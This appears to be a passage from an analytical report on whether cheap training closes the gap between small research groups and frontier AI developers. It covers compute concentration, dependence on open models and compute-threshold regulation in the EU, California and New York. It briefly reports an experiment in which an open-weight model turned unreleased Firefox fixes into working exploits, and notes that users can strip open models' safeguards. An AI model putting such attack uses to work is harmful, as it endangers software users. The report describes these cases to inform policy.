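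The estimates are fragile. The 352-fold figure is extrapolated from models a thousandth the size of many current ones, and nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers. The experiments also leave out training data, and the study stops in 2023.

Fogelson and colleagues accept that progress may depend on scale but argue that this doesn't affect their long-run result. An innovation that helps large runs more has the same effect as faster growth in frontier spending, and their theorem already allows that spending to grow faster by any exponential rate. On a bounded measure, small-budget and frontier models still converge.

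The reply is correct, but it leaves out how long convergence takes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, summarise the scale-dependent estimates as 1.5-fold progress a year for small runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier. With those rates in the earlier calculation, the gap peaks at 0.36 after 4.4 years, instead of 0.20 after 3.3 years. It takes nearly twenty years to fall to the level it reached after ten in the original version. A university planning its next decade would see little sign of convergence for much of that time.

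Other evidence suggests that progress at academic scale has been faster than 1.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, close to the original assumption, but because the figure measures time on a single popular target, it may partly reflect software that makes fuller use of the chips. The Tsinghua group's Puro-2B used a tenth of the compute of a company model from about two years earlier and nearly matched it. That is roughly threefold a year, though some of the saving came from text that other models had written.

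### Methods that small groups can't copy

The calculation also assumes that better algorithms reach everyone, but companies publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019, but released almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimate how much private methods matter. They collected benchmark scores and training compute for 809 language models released from October 2022 to March 2025, excluding reasoning models, and separated four influences on the scores: compute, release period, developer, and factors specific to each model. Between the first and last periods, progress shared by all developers had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. Differences between developers were larger. The most efficient got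 about 61 times as much out of each operation as a typical small developer.

At the frontier, however, compute mattered most, accounting for 77% of the best model's performance at the start of the two-year period and 88% at the end. The compute used for the best model rose nearly 5,000-fold in that time, though the figure for the later model, GPT-4.5, is an outside estimate. These results suggest that a small group couldn't reach the frontier even if it knew every company's methods.

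Prospects for small budgets look much better at lower levels of capability. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correction for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Mertens and colleagues attribute the 50-fold reduction about equally to shared progress and to company-specific methods. If outsiders can't copy those methods, they get only part of the reduction.

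The 50-fold figure, which compares Google's Flan-UL2 with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, also needs a correction that applies to low-budget models in general. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining it on 94 billion tokens. The compute in the comparison, about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, matches the retraining alone. Training the original model on 8 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly six times as much as Flan-UL2, so there is no saving in lifetime compute. The comparison shows instead that reaching a given level now takes little compute for someone who already has a larger model, which is also true of most low-budget multimodal projects.

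In the theory, secrecy slows convergence but doesn't prevent it. Fogelson and colleagues note that models trained on small budgets still catch up on bounded measures if they get any steady improvement. But convergence could be too slow to be useful in practice. At a fixed budget, reducible loss halves every 3.3 years with shared algorithms and hardware improvements, but would take 13 years to halve with hardware improvements alone.

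### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

The loss law describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Returns diminish because there is only so much to learn from that text. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at solving problems, so it can practise on harder ones as it improves and learn things that no human wrote down. *Meek Models*, by Gundlach and colleagues, leaves open whether its argument holds for reinforcement learning or for contests, where a stronger model can seek out the situations that its opponent handles worst.

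This may be the theory's weakest point, since the laboratories now use reinforcement learning heavily. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models appeared. Its method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated cases that had none, so the timing is uncertain. Small groups can afford some reinforcement learning, as SimpleSearch-VL showed, but that project taught a ready-made model one narrow skill. Nobody has shown that a small budget can buy the broad gains that frontier laboratories get from this stage.

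Compute also matters after training, because models often do better when they can reason for longer, use tools and revise their answers. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits, on tests of programming, mathematics and medicine. They also used earlier results from cybersecurity tests, some with even larger token budgets. Scores in mathematics, cybersecurity and some programming tasks kept rising well beyond the usual limits. Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets, solving problems they couldn't solve with small ones.

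A comparison at a low token limit can therefore make the frontier look closer than it is, and the error may grow with each new generation of models. The study didn't include small open models, so it is unclear how much they would gain from a higher limit. If they gained less, the true gap would be wider than most published scores suggest. Falling prices help narrow the gap, since a fixed budget for running models buys many more tokens each year. Fogelson and colleagues add that test scores have a ceiling here too, so extra tokens can't keep two models' scores apart indefinitely on a fixed test.

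### What evidence would decide it?

Ho and colleagues come closest to measuring this gap directly. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, where the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is about 0.56 units. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. With training compute held fixed, better algorithms alone would have raised a model by about 0.3 units a year. Cheaper hardware would add around 0.06 for a group with a fixed dollar budget. On this scale, a group with a small, fixed budget falls about 0.2 units further behind each year, or roughly four months of frontier progress.

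That result favours the view that the gap keeps growing, but it partly follows from the choice of scale. The scale has no upper limit and rises with the logarithm of compute, so by Fogelson and colleagues' theorem the gap can't close on it while the frontier's compute grows faster. The estimate is also very uncertain. The gain at fixed compute could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units, mainly because the calculation relies on three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate the effect of extra compute.

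Ho and colleagues also had too little data to check whether algorithms improve faster for large runs. A direct test would train models using the best published methods from each of several years at, say, 10²¹, 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given result fell equally fast at all three sizes, the original meek-models calculation would be better supported. If it fell much faster at the largest size, the scale-dependent account would be right, and groups with small budgets would have to wait longer to catch up. A university could do the smallest runs, but each of the largest would take a national supercomputer with 10,000 H100s between four and seven weeks, depending on how much of the chips' peak speed it achieves, so a company or a government would have to pay for it.

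For multimodal models, the most useful evidence would be a yearly comparison between the best model anyone can train for a fixed sum and the best model available. The comparison would have to use small models trained from scratch without data written by larger models, or else report the compute they inherited. The tests would have to be private and include tasks of different lengths, from reading one chart to a day's work on a computer, with token budgets large enough for each model to reach its limit. The meek-models theory predicts that the gap on single charts will already be shrinking, that the gap on longer tasks will widen before it shrinks, and that the difference between the longest tasks the two models can complete will keep growing. If the gap on single charts also kept widening for many years while the small models were still well below the highest possible score, the theory would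 be wrong about the timescale that matters to anyone planning now.

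## Does cheap training spread the ability to build capable AI?

Cheap training has made it possible for thousands of groups to adapt models that others have built. It has helped much less with building capable AI independently, which also requires a base model, enough computing power to run experiments, good data, and a way to serve the finished model to users. A few companies dominate most of these, to varying degrees.

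### Who creates models and who adapts them

Companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities working alone produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey that takes its list of models from Epoch AI. Five were collaborations between companies and universities, and two came from other organisations. OpenAI had a part in 19 of the models, Google in 12 and Alibaba in 11.

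Epoch AI picks the models on its list by hand, for example because they advanced the state of the art or attracted many citations. A university model that only matches a company's 2-billion-parameter model would rarely qualify. The count is therefore much better evidence of who leads than of how many groups can build something useful.

Far more groups adapt models than create them. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models on its site derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Developers had added 180 to 210 a day since January, so each day's additions were about twice the number of notable models in all of 2025. Few of these derivatives can matter much to anyone but their makers, since 1.5% of the site's repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

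### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google therefore both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

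A developer's models depend more on how many chips it can use than on how many it owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 17 times as much as two years earlier. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data centres and part of another.

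More than half of the world's AI computing power is still outside the five best-supplied frontier laboratories, but that may not last. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) works through a simple example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% share, at or slightly above the top of the actual estimate, and grow a third faster than the world total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. The example illustrates how quickly everyone else's share could shrink, and it assumes that both companies can keep paying for such growth.

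The gap is probably widest in computing for experiments. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing to serve users and half for research and development, so by the end of the year it had the equivalent of around 870,000 H100s for research. A university group with eight A100s has the equivalent of four H100s.

A small group can still find important methods. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, came from Stanford researchers in 2023, and the Apertus team used it in the final stages of training its Swiss public models. Small groups do best with methods like this one, whose benefits can be seen in a small model.

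A small model is cheap to serve to a department or a hospital, but serving around a billion people took half of OpenAI's computing. A university that can download the best open-weight model may not be able to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Storing them at two bytes each would fill the memory of nine machines with eight A100s apiece. Compression would reduce that number, but only severe compression would fit the model on one machine.

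Training text is the least concentrated of these inputs. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project for training language models, collected 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens, about 70% of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3. Removing duplicates took out only 2.13 trillion. But most of the text comes from a handful of open-source laboratories, and the team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to decide how often to sample each part. A university can download the data for free, but it would struggle to repeat those experiments.

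Data on how people use a model are harder to get. A company with a billion users can see which questions people ask and where its model fails, if its privacy rules allow it. Companies also keep their methods private. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came without training code and only four had open-source code. Developers most often released models through an API, a paid connection to their own servers that lets outsiders use a model but not inspect its internals.

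### Are open components enough?

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, expects capability to spread. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, it argues that people choose open models because they can inspect and modify them, keep their data private and often pay less. It cites figures from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that put the gap between open and closed models at 3% on some measures and show that the cost of running open models fell between sixfold and fiftyfold in three years.

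The best argument that cheap training spreads the ability to build capable AI is that a group adapting an open-weight model needs only the result of earlier research, so it doesn't need 870,000 chips to do research. Small teams have also reproduced some breakthroughs quickly. For example, a group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

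Training from scratch may be getting cheaper too. In September 2026, the start-up Magic reported that its recipe matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, or roughly $500,000 worth. That is about half the compute used to train GPT-3, according to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). A hundred A100s could do that much arithmetic in about five months, so it is within reach of a well-funded university cluster.

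Magic measured how well its model predicts unseen text, but predicting text is only the first step towards a useful assistant. The reduction in compute also varied by comparison. On mathematical reasoning, Magic's recipe needed 127 times less compute than DeepSeek's but only 15 times less than Nvidia's recipe for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The $500,000 covers one training run, not the research that led to the recipe.

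Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubts that efficiency can make up for a large shortage of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways that companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute might catch up. They could invent better methods, but the richest companies can test more ideas and pay more for researchers. They could copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can copy theirs too, and each copied method requires a new training run, during which the leaders keep improving. Or they could train on the leaders' outputs, which Ho considers the most promising option.

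A university can afford to train a model on another model's outputs. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from 2025. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, training a 7-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about two days on eight A100s. A model of that size that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored 92.8% on the mathematics test MATH, close to R1's 97.3%. The gap was wider on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 49.1% and R1 scored 71.5%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 33.8% on the same test. Ho guesses that this method reduces the compute a company needs several-fold, but not tenfold across a broad range of abilities.

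A university group has far less than a tenth of the frontier's compute, so Ho's argument applies to it much more strongly. But the argument is about who leads, which may not matter to someone who wants a model to read medical forms or count cells in microscope images.

A position between these two is that the answer depends on the task and on what companies choose to release. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that capabilities spread as they get cheaper, while the largest investors keep reaching new ones first. Ho adds that the distance between open models and the frontier depends heavily on which developers publish their weights. This middle position fits the evidence best. Open components have allowed many more people to adapt existing models, and small teams can now train modest base models, but neither change has weakened the leading companies' hold on large-scale experiments. The spread of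 adaptation also depends on companies' release decisions, which universities don't control.

### One researcher and $10 million

In October 2026 the start-up Mirendil released results for Mirendil-Base, a coding model with between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters. One researcher, working with AI agents, trained it from scratch in three and a half months for less than $10 million in compute, according to Mirendil (2026). The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, while the researcher decided what to try and which results to trust.

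字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), a Chinese article about the project, reports that the budget also covered data processing, research experiments and the agents' use of AI models. Mirendil used only public data and did not train on other models' outputs.

Mirendil-Base scored 0.222 on a test of predicting code in new repositories, where lower is better. It beat GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron but trailed Kimi K3, which scored 0.193. 字母榜 points out that post-training usually makes a model worse at this kind of prediction. Kimi K3 had been post-trained and Mirendil-Base hadn't, so the real gap is probably wider.

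The project is good evidence that building a large model now takes fewer people, but not much evidence about what is possible on an academic budget. Ten million dollars is about 5,900 times the estimated cost of Open-Qwen2VL's final run and over 200 times that of Molmo2's. At the Brown survey's cloud price, it would rent a machine with eight A100s for 77 years. Mirendil also has about 20 staff, many from leading laboratories, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) puts its announced funding at $1.2 billion. Since the model handles only code, its success doesn't show that the same approach would work for images.

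Cheaper labour should especially help groups that have chips but few engineers, such as some national computing centres. But it could help frontier companies even more. Ho notes that they can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research, which could widen their lead even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

### Dependence on Qwen

The best-known low-budget multimodal models rely heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, though there seems to be no count of how many low-budget models use each backbone. Open-Qwen2VL, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and Molmo2-8B use Qwen language models, and the search agents SimpleSearch-VL and OpenSearch-VL start from Qwen3-VL. Ai2 also released a version of Molmo2 that uses its own Olmo backbone, so the dependence on Qwen is partly a choice.

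Wider figures show the same pattern. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models, including some that accept images. It counted new derivatives on Hugging Face each month, excluding those with five or fewer downloads and copies that people had only repackaged to run on their own computers. Qwen's share of these derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The share of Meta's Llama family peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

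The February figure may be unusually high because Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 that month, but Qwen's share had been at least 40% since May 2025. Small models account for much of Qwen's popularity. Six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had about as many downloads in February as all models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral. These are the sizes that a university group can afford to train further.

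Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that developers had made more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, twice Hugging Face's count, possibly because Alibaba included other sites or counted more loosely. By Hugging Face's figures, Google's models came second with 82,506 derivatives, so Qwen is dominant but not the only option. Still, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* that overtaking Qwen in adoption in 2026 looked impossible.

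Licences determine how much this dependence matters. Alibaba released the open Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. A company can't withdraw that permission from people who follow the terms. Other licences are narrower. Alibaba limited the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to research and other non-commercial use. Meta's terms for the multimodal Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models grant no rights to people living in the European Union or companies based there.

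Some developers have also become less willing to release their best models openly. As of April 2026, Ho saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. Meta's chief executive published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but the company reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, and then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. But Baidu opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 as an open-weight model in July 2026.

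Security could give developers or governments a reason to restrict open-weight releases, because nobody can withdraw a model's weights after finding that it can carry out attacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported using GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to attack Firefox. The model took security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users and turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

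### What if open releases stopped?

If new open-weight releases stopped, a university group could keep using every model it had downloaded under a permanent licence. It could still train an old backbone to process new kinds of images, which might be enough for years on tasks where performance has a natural ceiling. On harder tasks, the group would fall behind quickly. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by about four months on average, and a two-year halt would widen that gap to about 28 months.

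If Alibaba alone stopped releasing open models, groups could switch to models from Google, Microsoft, Mistral or Ai2. They would have to repeat some experiments, because a training recipe tuned for one base model may work less well on another. If every developer stopped, the groups would need to train their own base models.

Small backbones are affordable to train. The Tsinghua group's Puro-2B cost $6,900 and came within three points of a Qwen model of similar size. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes how one person trained a larger text-only model in 43 hours on eight rented B200s. The model scored 0.384 on CORE, a collection of language tests, well above GPT-2's 0.257. The same computation would take about two and a half weeks on eight A100s.

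But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Vergnes saved money by training on only 17 tokens per parameter, while Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on about 4,400. Companies keep raising this ratio because extra training improves a small model without making it more expensive to run. Epoch AI found that data per parameter in open-weight models had grown about threefold a year since 2022. Each new generation of small models is therefore harder for a university to replace.

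Groups would also lose the large open models that write captions and example answers for them. They could pay for a closed model instead, but developers' terms often forbid using its outputs to train competing models. Otherwise, they would have to use older open models, which make more mistakes, or human annotators, who cost more.

### Can public computing fill the gap?

Xu and colleagues, who built Apertus, present public models as the alternative to depending on a few providers. They report that the smaller model processed 5,474 tokens per second on each chip while training on text, images and audio. At that speed, training on its 4 trillion additional tokens would take about 203,000 GPU-hours, or eight days on a tenth of Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could supply that many GPU-hours in about seven minutes.

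The table compares public machines with the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for frontier developers at the end of 2025.

| User or machine | Equivalent in H100s | OpenAI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.1-fold |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 1.5-fold |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | 73-fold |
| Alps, Switzerland | about 10,000 | 174-fold |
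| Isambard-AI, Britain | about 5,400 | 320-fold |
| Eight A100s | 4 | 436,000-fold |

JUPITER, which opened in September 2025, is part of EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme. If it did nothing else, it could supply 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of a frontier training run, in a little over six months. It couldn't also supply the computing for the experiments that a frontier company runs beforehand. EuroHPC machines have already produced useful smaller models. For example, a group of universities and companies trained EuroLLM-9B, a text model for European languages, on Spain's MareNostrum 5.

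In 2025 the European Commission proposed "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and the British government promised to increase its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. A site with 100,000 H100s would have about 6% of OpenAI's 2025 capacity, which has been growing about fourfold a year.

The United States has spread its public support more thinly. Its National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024 and shares computing time from federal agencies and companies among hundreds of research and teaching projects. The pilot helps individual groups run experiments but isn't designed to produce a large base model.

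The main US public investment in open models goes through Ai2. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for an Ai2-led project to build open multimodal models for science. At the rate OpenAI plans for 2026, it would spend that much on computing in a little over a day. Ai2 has still achieved a lot with small budgets. Stanford HAI reports that Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, mainly because of careful data selection.

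Public programmes have to choose between shared models and many small projects. The 203,000 GPU-hours for the second round of training on Apertus 8B would be enough for about 430 runs the size of Open-Qwen2VL's. As long as Alibaba and others keep releasing good backbones, the small projects may well produce more useful research. If those releases stopped, most of the small projects would need a public backbone to start from, and building a competitive one takes years of experience as well as chips. A government that started only then would leave its universities with ageing models until it had built one.

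## Do rules based on training compute still work?

The main laws on advanced AI place duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. These rules still cover most of the companies likely to reach a new capability first, and they apply to almost no university groups. But they don't cover later models that reach the same capability with less compute than the thresholds, and some models close to the frontier already fall below them.

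### Why regulators count operations

Regulators want to identify which models need checking before they are released to the public. Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists, but its developer knows roughly how much compute training will take, because the chips have to be reserved in advance. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the highest compute threshold, so the notice can be due before training starts.

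Compute is also a rough guide to capability. It combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers can estimate it from chip records or by assuming six operations per parameter per token, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect measure, but it considered a precise list of relevant capabilities and tasks unworkable.

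A high threshold also singles out well-funded developers. At the Brown survey's cloud price, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $41 million on A100s, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $410 million. Newer chips lower these figures, but a developer that can pay for such a run can also pay for safety tests.

### The thresholds in Europe and the United States

The AI Act has two levels. The lower one covers general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model that only transcribes speech doesn't count even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and an unusually versatile model counts even below 10²³ FLOP.

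Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the duties in the current text. The provider, normally the organisation that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

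The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". The model's provider must also test it, including by deliberately attacking it, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this threshold, as the European Commission's *Article 51* shows.

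On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can inspect models, restrict access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

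University models influenced where the Commission set the lower threshold. Its consultation draft proposed 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The draft's examples included several models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research. The Commission decided that the law shouldn't cover such models, dropped them from the examples and raised the threshold to 10²³ FLOP. The Tsinghua group's Puro-2B, at 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, would have been above the draft threshold but is well below the final one.

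Even so, the lower level covers many models. By the time the guidelines came out in July 2025, Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP, and possibly 126 more, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If a developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

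New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally had its own definitions, but amendments brought them largely into line with California's. Congress has not passed a comparable law.

### What happens to a model built on someone else's?

LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 added about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP of training to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which had already used 1.8 × 10²⁴. Under EU rules, a group that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. As a guide, the Commission treats a change as significant if it took more than a third of the original model's training compute.

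| Rule | Threshold | Compute that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁴ (Qwen3-8B) | Alibaba has duties |
| EU, modified model | 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of Qwen3-8B's | 5 × 10²¹ (added) | The group has no duties |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁴ (total) | No extra duties for anyone |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ operations | at most 1.8 × 10²⁴ (total) | No duties for anyone |

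The group's training compute is below the one-third limit by a factor of 120. Reaching it would take one machine with eight A100s about 19 years. Even then, the group would only have to document its own changes and the data it added.

Alibaba's duties are also light. The Act exempts providers from the documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence, publish its parameters and don't charge for it, unless the model poses systemic risk. For Qwen3-8B, Alibaba therefore needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. It released the model before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to comply.

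The one-third rule works poorly in this case. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 adds image processing to Qwen3-8B, which looks like a significant change in capability, yet the addition took only 0.3% as much compute as training Qwen3-8B. The European Commission treats the fraction as a guide and can look at individual cases, but its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A regulator that relied on the fraction alone would miss most new abilities that low-budget projects add.

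The rule can become much stricter when the original model's compute is secret. If a group can't find it out or estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant fixed threshold, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model. Open-Sora 2.0 started from Flux and used around 9 × 10²² FLOP, so a similar project that couldn't estimate the compute behind its starting model would count as a provider. A group with one machine would still need more than a year of continuous training to reach this lower limit.

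### Inherited compute, distillation and synthetic data

The EU counts compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it counts only operations that directly update the model's parameters. To assess systemic risk, it also counts the compute used to produce any weights the developer started from and to generate private synthetic data, including examples the developer discarded. It doesn't count compute used for public synthetic data, safety tests or failed experiments.

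If LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's captions were private, the roughly 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP used to produce them would count towards the 10²⁵ total but not towards the one-third limit. The total would rise by less than half a percent.

Distillation matters more, because the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count. Suppose a developer trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens generated privately with DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Generating the text takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and training on it takes 1.7 × 10²⁰. Both count, but the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train R1's base model doesn't. The developer can therefore acquire much of R1's reasoning ability while adding only about 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to the legal total.

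A small developer often can't know how much compute went into the model it copies from, which is a practical reason to leave that compute out of the total. Counting it could also make a student with a laptop responsible for a frontier-sized amount. Leaving it out, however, makes the total a weaker indicator of what the finished model can do.

California's definition counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other important changes. But a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, that much compute themselves, so a group that makes small changes to a frontier model seems to be outside the law. The law doesn't explain how to treat distillation or synthetic data. New York's original bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, far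 more than any university project described here cost.

### When a university does become a provider

Universities that train large models from scratch can't rely on the one-third rule. Training Apertus 8B took about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the EU's general-purpose threshold. The 70-billion-parameter version took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 70% of the systemic-risk threshold, and training it on another 7 trillion tokens would put it over that threshold.

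Its developers would then have to carry out the full set of tests and security measures, even though the model is well behind the frontier on images. They could argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models, but they would have to supply the evidence. Releasing the weights openly wouldn't exempt them, even though protecting weights from theft makes little sense when anyone can download them.

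The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and a model reaches the EU market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Uploading a model to a public site can count as commercial supply even if the download is free, so a university working with a company cannot assume that the exemption applies.

Many academic groups license their models only for non-commercial use. Under the Commission's interpretation, such a licence isn't open-source, so a university that counted as a provider would lose the exemption from the documentation duties and have more paperwork than it would under a permissive licence.

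### Could a dangerous model stay below the threshold?

Some capable models already fall below the compute thresholds in these rules. Kimi K2.5 took little more than half the EU's systemic-risk threshold to train, and it scored within about six points of the leader in Vals AI's exam-style test. California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss more models. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than that. If California's method of counting compute gives the same totals, most of those models are not "frontier models" under its law, although Anthropic may still have duties for its largest ones.

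These are expensive company models, so they don't show that a university can train a dangerous one. There is no good evidence that any low-budget multimodal model has dangerous capabilities. Image-understanding scores are weak evidence either way, because how well a model reads charts may have little to do with whether it can help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer. Measuring those risks requires separate tests of biology, chemistry and hacking, which low-budget projects rarely report.

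A more plausible danger is a small change to a powerful open-weight model. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed that an attacker can use such a model without training one.

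The one-third rule makes the original provider responsible for almost all of these changes. That is reasonable where the provider can foresee them. The Commission applies the rule because it thinks a provider can't foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that the provider should plan for small ones. But no provider can withdraw weights after someone has misused them.

Specialised science models create another gap. The EU's threshold covers models that generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission gives a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as an example of a model outside the rules. By the same reasoning, a model that designs proteins but can't use language would probably be outside them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI tried to cover biological models by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological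 sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The same capability at a lower price

Better algorithms create a different problem for a fixed compute threshold. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP set in 2023 covers the capabilities that amount of compute could produce then, but developers can now reach the same capabilities with less compute. The table applies the estimates of algorithmic progress given earlier to a model that needed exactly 10²⁵ FLOP.

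| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute needed after 3 years | Time until 10²³ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 11 years |
| 2.5-fold | 6.4 × 10²³ | 5 years |
| 2.8-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 4.5 years |

A hundred A100s could supply 10²³ FLOP in about three months. The table assumes that small developers get the same methods as large ones, which is uncertain. It also leaves out distillation, which would speed things up.

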